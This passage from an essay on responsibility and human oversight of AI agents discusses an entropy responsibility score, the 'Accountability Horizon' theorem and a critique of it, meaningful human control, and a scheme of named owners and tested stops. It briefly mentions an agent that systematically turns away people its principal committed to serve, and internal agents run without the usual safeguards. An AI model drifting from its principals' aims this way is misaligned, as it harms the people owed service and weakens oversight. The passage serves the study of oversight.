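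Her authority exceeds her ability too, but limiting it to 24 refusals would be a mistake, because nobody knows in advance which ones she will need to reverse. The engineers on HAVEit, a European project on automated vehicles, faced a similar difficulty. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the car could take over, but the driver could still override it. The engineers knowingly accepted this inconsistency because the law required that drivers always be able to override the automation. For an overseer, it makes more sense to apply the condition case by case, so that she should be able to judge any refusal she decides to reverse.

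The agent meets the conditions easily because it answers for nothing. If the shop cuts the team leader's responsibility to 24 refusals, neither the leader nor the agent has too much responsibility, but nobody in the table answers for the other 36. The conditions allow this gap because they only limit what each controller answers for. The engineers expected the rest to fall to the people behind the machine, whom they placed in a wider system outside the control loop. Someone still has to decide whether those people are the shop's managers, the software vendor or both.

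### Measuring how much a person determines

The conditions also don't reveal how much a person actually contributes to the outcome. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, proposed a way to calculate this from entropy, the measure of spread that Conant and Ashby used for a regulator's outcomes. In the simplest case, a machine makes a recommendation Y and a person makes the final decision Z. The person's responsibility is

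H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. The score is 0 if the recommendation settles the decision and 1 if it gives no clue to it. Douer and Meyer are measuring causal responsibility, meaning the person's part in producing outcomes, and not blame.

For example, an agent recommends approving half of all claims and refusing the other half, and a reviewer departs from 5% of each. She still approves half of the claims overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

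−0.05·log₂(0.05) − 0.95·log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.29

so she scores about 0.29. The score is much higher than 5% because an observer who knows the recommendation can't tell which decisions she will change. If she departed from only one recommendation in 200, she would score about 0.05.

A company can use the score to find approvers who have almost no effect on the outcome, regardless of their job descriptions. This would partly address Ben Green's worry that human oversight may exist mainly to make a flawed system look legitimate. But the score measures only how much a reviewer changes, not whether the changes are good.

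| What the reviewer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Corrects the 5% of recommendations that are wrong | 0.29 |
| Reverses a random 5% | 0.29 |
| Checks every claim carefully and finds nothing to change | 0 |
| Accepts every recommendation unread | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every claim | 1 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 |

(The first row assumes that the agent's errors are equally common among approvals and refusals.) The last reviewer scores 0 because anyone who knows the agent's recommendation can predict her decision perfectly. Yet she causes every customer to get the opposite of what the agent recommended.

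The score also changes with the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent starts recommending approval for 95% of claims, and the reviewer still reverses a random 5%. The final decisions are now easier to guess, so H(Z) falls to about 0.45 bits and her score rises to 0.63. If the shop divided blame by this score, her share would more than double even though her own behaviour had not changed.

Because the score averages over many decisions, it says little about the one customer who lost £80.

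### A theorem about responsibility that nobody can carry

Neither the engineers' conditions nor the entropy score requires that everyone's shares add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make this a requirement, and claim to prove that it becomes impossible to meet when AI agents are autonomous enough. They give each person and each agent a share of the responsibility for every type of outcome, and set four axioms that a legitimate division must satisfy:

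- **Attributability:** a party can have a share only if its action affects the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a party's share can't exceed the probability that it gave the outcome beforehand, given its own action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents influence one another. The refund department has such a loop if the team leader corrects the agent's refusals and the agent adapts to her corrections. Let n be the number of parties in the smallest such loop.

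An agent's autonomy is the product of two fractions: how often it does things its supervisor would seldom choose, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If these are 0.875 and 0.8, its autonomy is 0.7. Λ is the lowest autonomy of any agent in such loops.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so by attributability nobody else can have a share.
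2. Each party has to predict choices that are partly hidden from it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can therefore foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. This includes the agents, which can't fully predict how the others will respond to them.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ, so all n parties together can carry at most n(1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if n(1 − Λ) is less than 1.

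Rearranging the last step gives the condition for impossibility:

Λ > 1 − 1/n

Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold 1 − 1/n the *Accountability Horizon*. For the team leader and one agent, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent's autonomy is 0.7, the leader and the agent can each carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can carry at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 is left that neither can carry. This contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

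The paper works through examples of invented organisations. A hospital where doctors and diagnostic agents form a loop of three has an autonomy of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.667. A trading firm has the same threshold and an autonomy of 0.621. If the firm's agents became slightly more independent and its autonomy rose to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility would have no owner.

According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, more audits can't close this gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous. An organisation above the threshold has to reduce autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or assign it to people who couldn't foresee or affect the outcome. The last option resembles a moral crumple zone. They also suggest that agents shouldn't observe and adapt to their reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. This is sensible even without the theorem, because mutual adaptation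 makes a loop harder to predict.

### The axiom that does the work

The theorem depends heavily on the foreseeability bound, which causes problems even when no AI is involved. Suppose two warehouse workers stack boxes badly, each foreseeing a 1% chance that the stack will fall on someone, and it does. Under this bound, neither worker can bear more than 1% of the responsibility, so together they can bear only 2%. The other 98% belongs to nobody, although the workers built the stack. Most serious accidents are unlikely beforehand, so the axioms would fail in many of the cases that inquiries examine.

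Tibebu and Shemtaga try to show that autonomy makes the difference by proving that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. They divide responsibility in proportion to foresight, but this respects the bound only if the probabilities that the parties foresaw add up to at least 1.

The paper derives that sum from the NESS test, a legal test under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. But a test of causation doesn't set a minimum for how likely anyone thought the harm was. Low autonomy doesn't set one either, because it only raises the maximum foresight. If an agent with no autonomy replaces one of the warehouse workers and also gives the accident a 1% chance, the pair is below the threshold and 98% of the responsibility is still unassigned. The paper therefore doesn't establish the sharp boundary it claims between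 organisations that can assign responsibility and those that can't.

The theorem's ceiling is doubtful when an outcome is common. Suppose a planner and an agent with an autonomy of 0.7 schedule deliveries together, and at least one delivery is late on 90% of days. Anyone who knows this record can foresee a late delivery with a probability of about 0.9, even if they cannot predict anything the agent does, but the ceiling would be 0.3. The proof limits how much a party's knowledge can reveal about the outcome, not the probability the party assigns to it. An intermediate step in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final ceiling leaves it out.

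Computer experiments on 3,000 randomly generated organisations matched the theorem every time, but the match was guaranteed because the program calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiments test only whether the model is internally consistent, and that checking whether it describes real organisations would require measuring autonomy in them. The model assumes that the connections between the parties stay fixed and that swings around the loop die out.

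The arithmetic is a poor guide in practice for two reasons. First, an agent in a loop of two exceeds the threshold only if it spends more than half its time doing things its supervisor would seldom choose, and most managers would switch off such an agent. Second, the arithmetic makes responsibility easier to assign in larger loops, which seems backwards, because spreading a decision over more people usually makes it harder to find someone who will answer for it. With an autonomy of 0.7, two parties can carry only 0.6 of the responsibility, but four could carry 1.2.

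Tibebu and Shemtaga justify the bound partly by the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people have no duty to do the impossible. This is a good reason to excuse someone who could neither foresee nor prevent a harm. But the warehouse workers could have restacked the boxes, and a 1% risk of injuring someone was reason enough to do so.

The other justification is a legal idea under which a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that its act caused the harm, as assessed after the harm occurs. A factory might foresee a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a neighbour ill, but once the neighbour falls ill, the probability that the factory caused the illness might be 60%. The foreseeability bound would use the one-in-a-thousand figure, while the legal idea uses the 60%.

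The bound does not hold under strict liability, where the keeper of a dangerous animal may owe the full cost of an attack that was very unlikely. Under *joint and several liability*, each of several wrongdoers can owe the victim the whole sum. If the shop and a courier company were jointly liable for a customer's £80 loss, she could claim the full amount from either, but she couldn't collect it twice. This also departs from the idea that each party has a fixed share and the shares add up to 1. The customer can still recover all her money if one company is bankrupt, and the two companies settle the split between themselves.

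Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability as a precedent for the shared accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need. They acknowledge that their impossibility result no longer holds if it's enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, but they leave the method for assigning responsibility to groups for a later paper. So even if their proof were sound, it would show only that one strict way of dividing responsibility among individuals fails. Lawmakers can choose another, as they did with joint and several liability long before AI agents existed.

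### Meaningful human control

Instead of dividing responsibility into shares, one can ask whether people control a system in a way that justifies holding them responsible for it. *Meaningful human control* is a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two conditions in 2018, which Baum and colleagues apply to AI agents:

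- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, distinguish meaningful human control from effective control. A drug dealer may control his attack dog effectively, but they want the kind of control a police officer has over a well-trained police dog. A control diagram could show the same gain and delay for both dogs, so telling them apart would require facts about law and society.

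Flemisch and colleagues explain that the idea builds on guidance control, a philosophical theory under which people can be responsible for something they couldn't avoid at the time if they could have acted earlier. That is why people blame a driver who sets off exhausted and falls asleep. The theory also explains the warehouse case better than the foreseeability bound, because it bases responsibility on what the workers could have done about the risk rather than on how likely they thought the accident was.

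Tracking is the condition closest to control theory, because a modeller can test it by changing a reason and watching whether the behaviour changes. If the shop decides that customers with small claims no longer need a receipt, the agent should stop refusing them for lacking one. But an agent can respond well to the reasons for each action, which Baum and colleagues call *proximal* reasons, and miss the wider, *distal* ones. In their example, an agent arranges a research leader's meetings and has a good reason for each one it declines, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, it turns away mostly students, whom she has committed to supervise. To notice this, she has to look at the pattern as well as the individual decisions.

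It can also be unclear whose reasons the system should track. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp points out that some reasons may apply to everyone. If everyone has a reason to treat customers fairly, an agent that treats them fairly isn't tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking can't identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons belong to roles. The job of head of customer service, for example, comes with a duty to these customers that a passer-by doesn't have. This helps if the organisation has defined its roles clearly, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when the head of customer service wants short queues and the finance director wants fewer refunds, since both reasons come with their jobs.

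Tracing requires somebody to be in a position to bear responsibility, a condition that overlaps with the knowledge an effective overseer needs. However, the person who meets it might never have to explain anything. Baum and colleagues therefore add *strict moral answerability*, under which whoever sets an agent's rules owes an explanation for what it does, even when they aren't at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This duty covers the manager who is surprised by what her agent learned after six months, the kind of case that led Matthias to describe a responsibility gap.

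A moral duty to explain is weaker than accountability as Bovens defines it, because there may be no forum that can act if the manager stays silent.

### A named owner, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues list what an organisation must be able to show, instead of putting responsibility into the equations. They wrote mainly for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but want businesses, hospitals and governments that use it to answer the same questions. An organisation's explanation of who can say no to an AI system should contain four things. The entries for the refund department are invented.

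| Element | What the shop might publish |
|---|---|
| A named decision owner | The name of the head of customer service, who approved the agent |
| A date | The arrangement took effect on 1 March |
| A number that others can check | Reviewers challenged 60 of 2,000 refusals and changed 14 |
| A stop that someone has used or tested | Staff stopped the agent in a drill on 12 April, and an outside observer timed it at nine minutes |

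If nobody has used or tested the stop, the organisation should admit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a procedure.

Two of these elements fit easily into a control model. The number is a measurement, and the drill shows whether the stop works and how long it takes. If the agent refuses two valid claims a minute, a stop that takes nine minutes allows 18 more wrong refusals after somebody decides to act. The name fits less easily because it can't be calculated, so the organisation has to appoint someone and give that person authority.

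They also want a record of each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record should state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether the organisation can still reverse it. Staff add the result later. If they write down an objection only after the decision, the record can show that somebody objected but not that the objection could have changed the decision.

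When something goes seriously wrong, a review should judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Suppose the head of customer service tested the agent carefully before letting it refuse claims of up to £100, answered a clerk's objection in writing, and was unlucky. Reviewers could use the record to defend her decision, but it would count against her if it showed that she had ignored the objection without giving a reason.

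An agent needs an entry of its own, because it can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions the purpose requires, and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. They warn that the survey is rough and that a company selling control tools commissioned it.

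The expiry date may be the most useful of these requirements. Most oversight fails when people stop paying attention, but an agent with an expiry date stops running if its owner forgets about it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record makes people answerable but doesn't by itself make them accountable. If it can't lead to a correction, a repair or a penalty, they write, "the name is decoration". The number of changed refusals also doesn't show how good the reviews are, since all 14 changes might be mistakes by the reviewers. The shop would still need planted errors to find that out.

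Naming an owner can also create a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to preserve everyone's part in a decision, and they recognise that one person won't always be responsible for a complex failure. The engineers' conditions from 2012 offer further protection. Before the shop publishes the team leader's name next to 60 refusals a day, it should check that she has the time to review them and the authority to reverse them.

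There is little direct evidence that the scheme would work. The paper lists fifty older arrangements with a similar purpose, including referees, juries and product recalls, some of which it says have failed badly. It doesn't test the four requirements in any organisation. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

The scheme would still have helped the Australian committee that questioned OpenAI about the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had already published who approved running its internal agents without the usual safeguards, the committee could have asked for that person by name, regardless of whom the company chose to send. But it would have needed the legal power to make that person attend.
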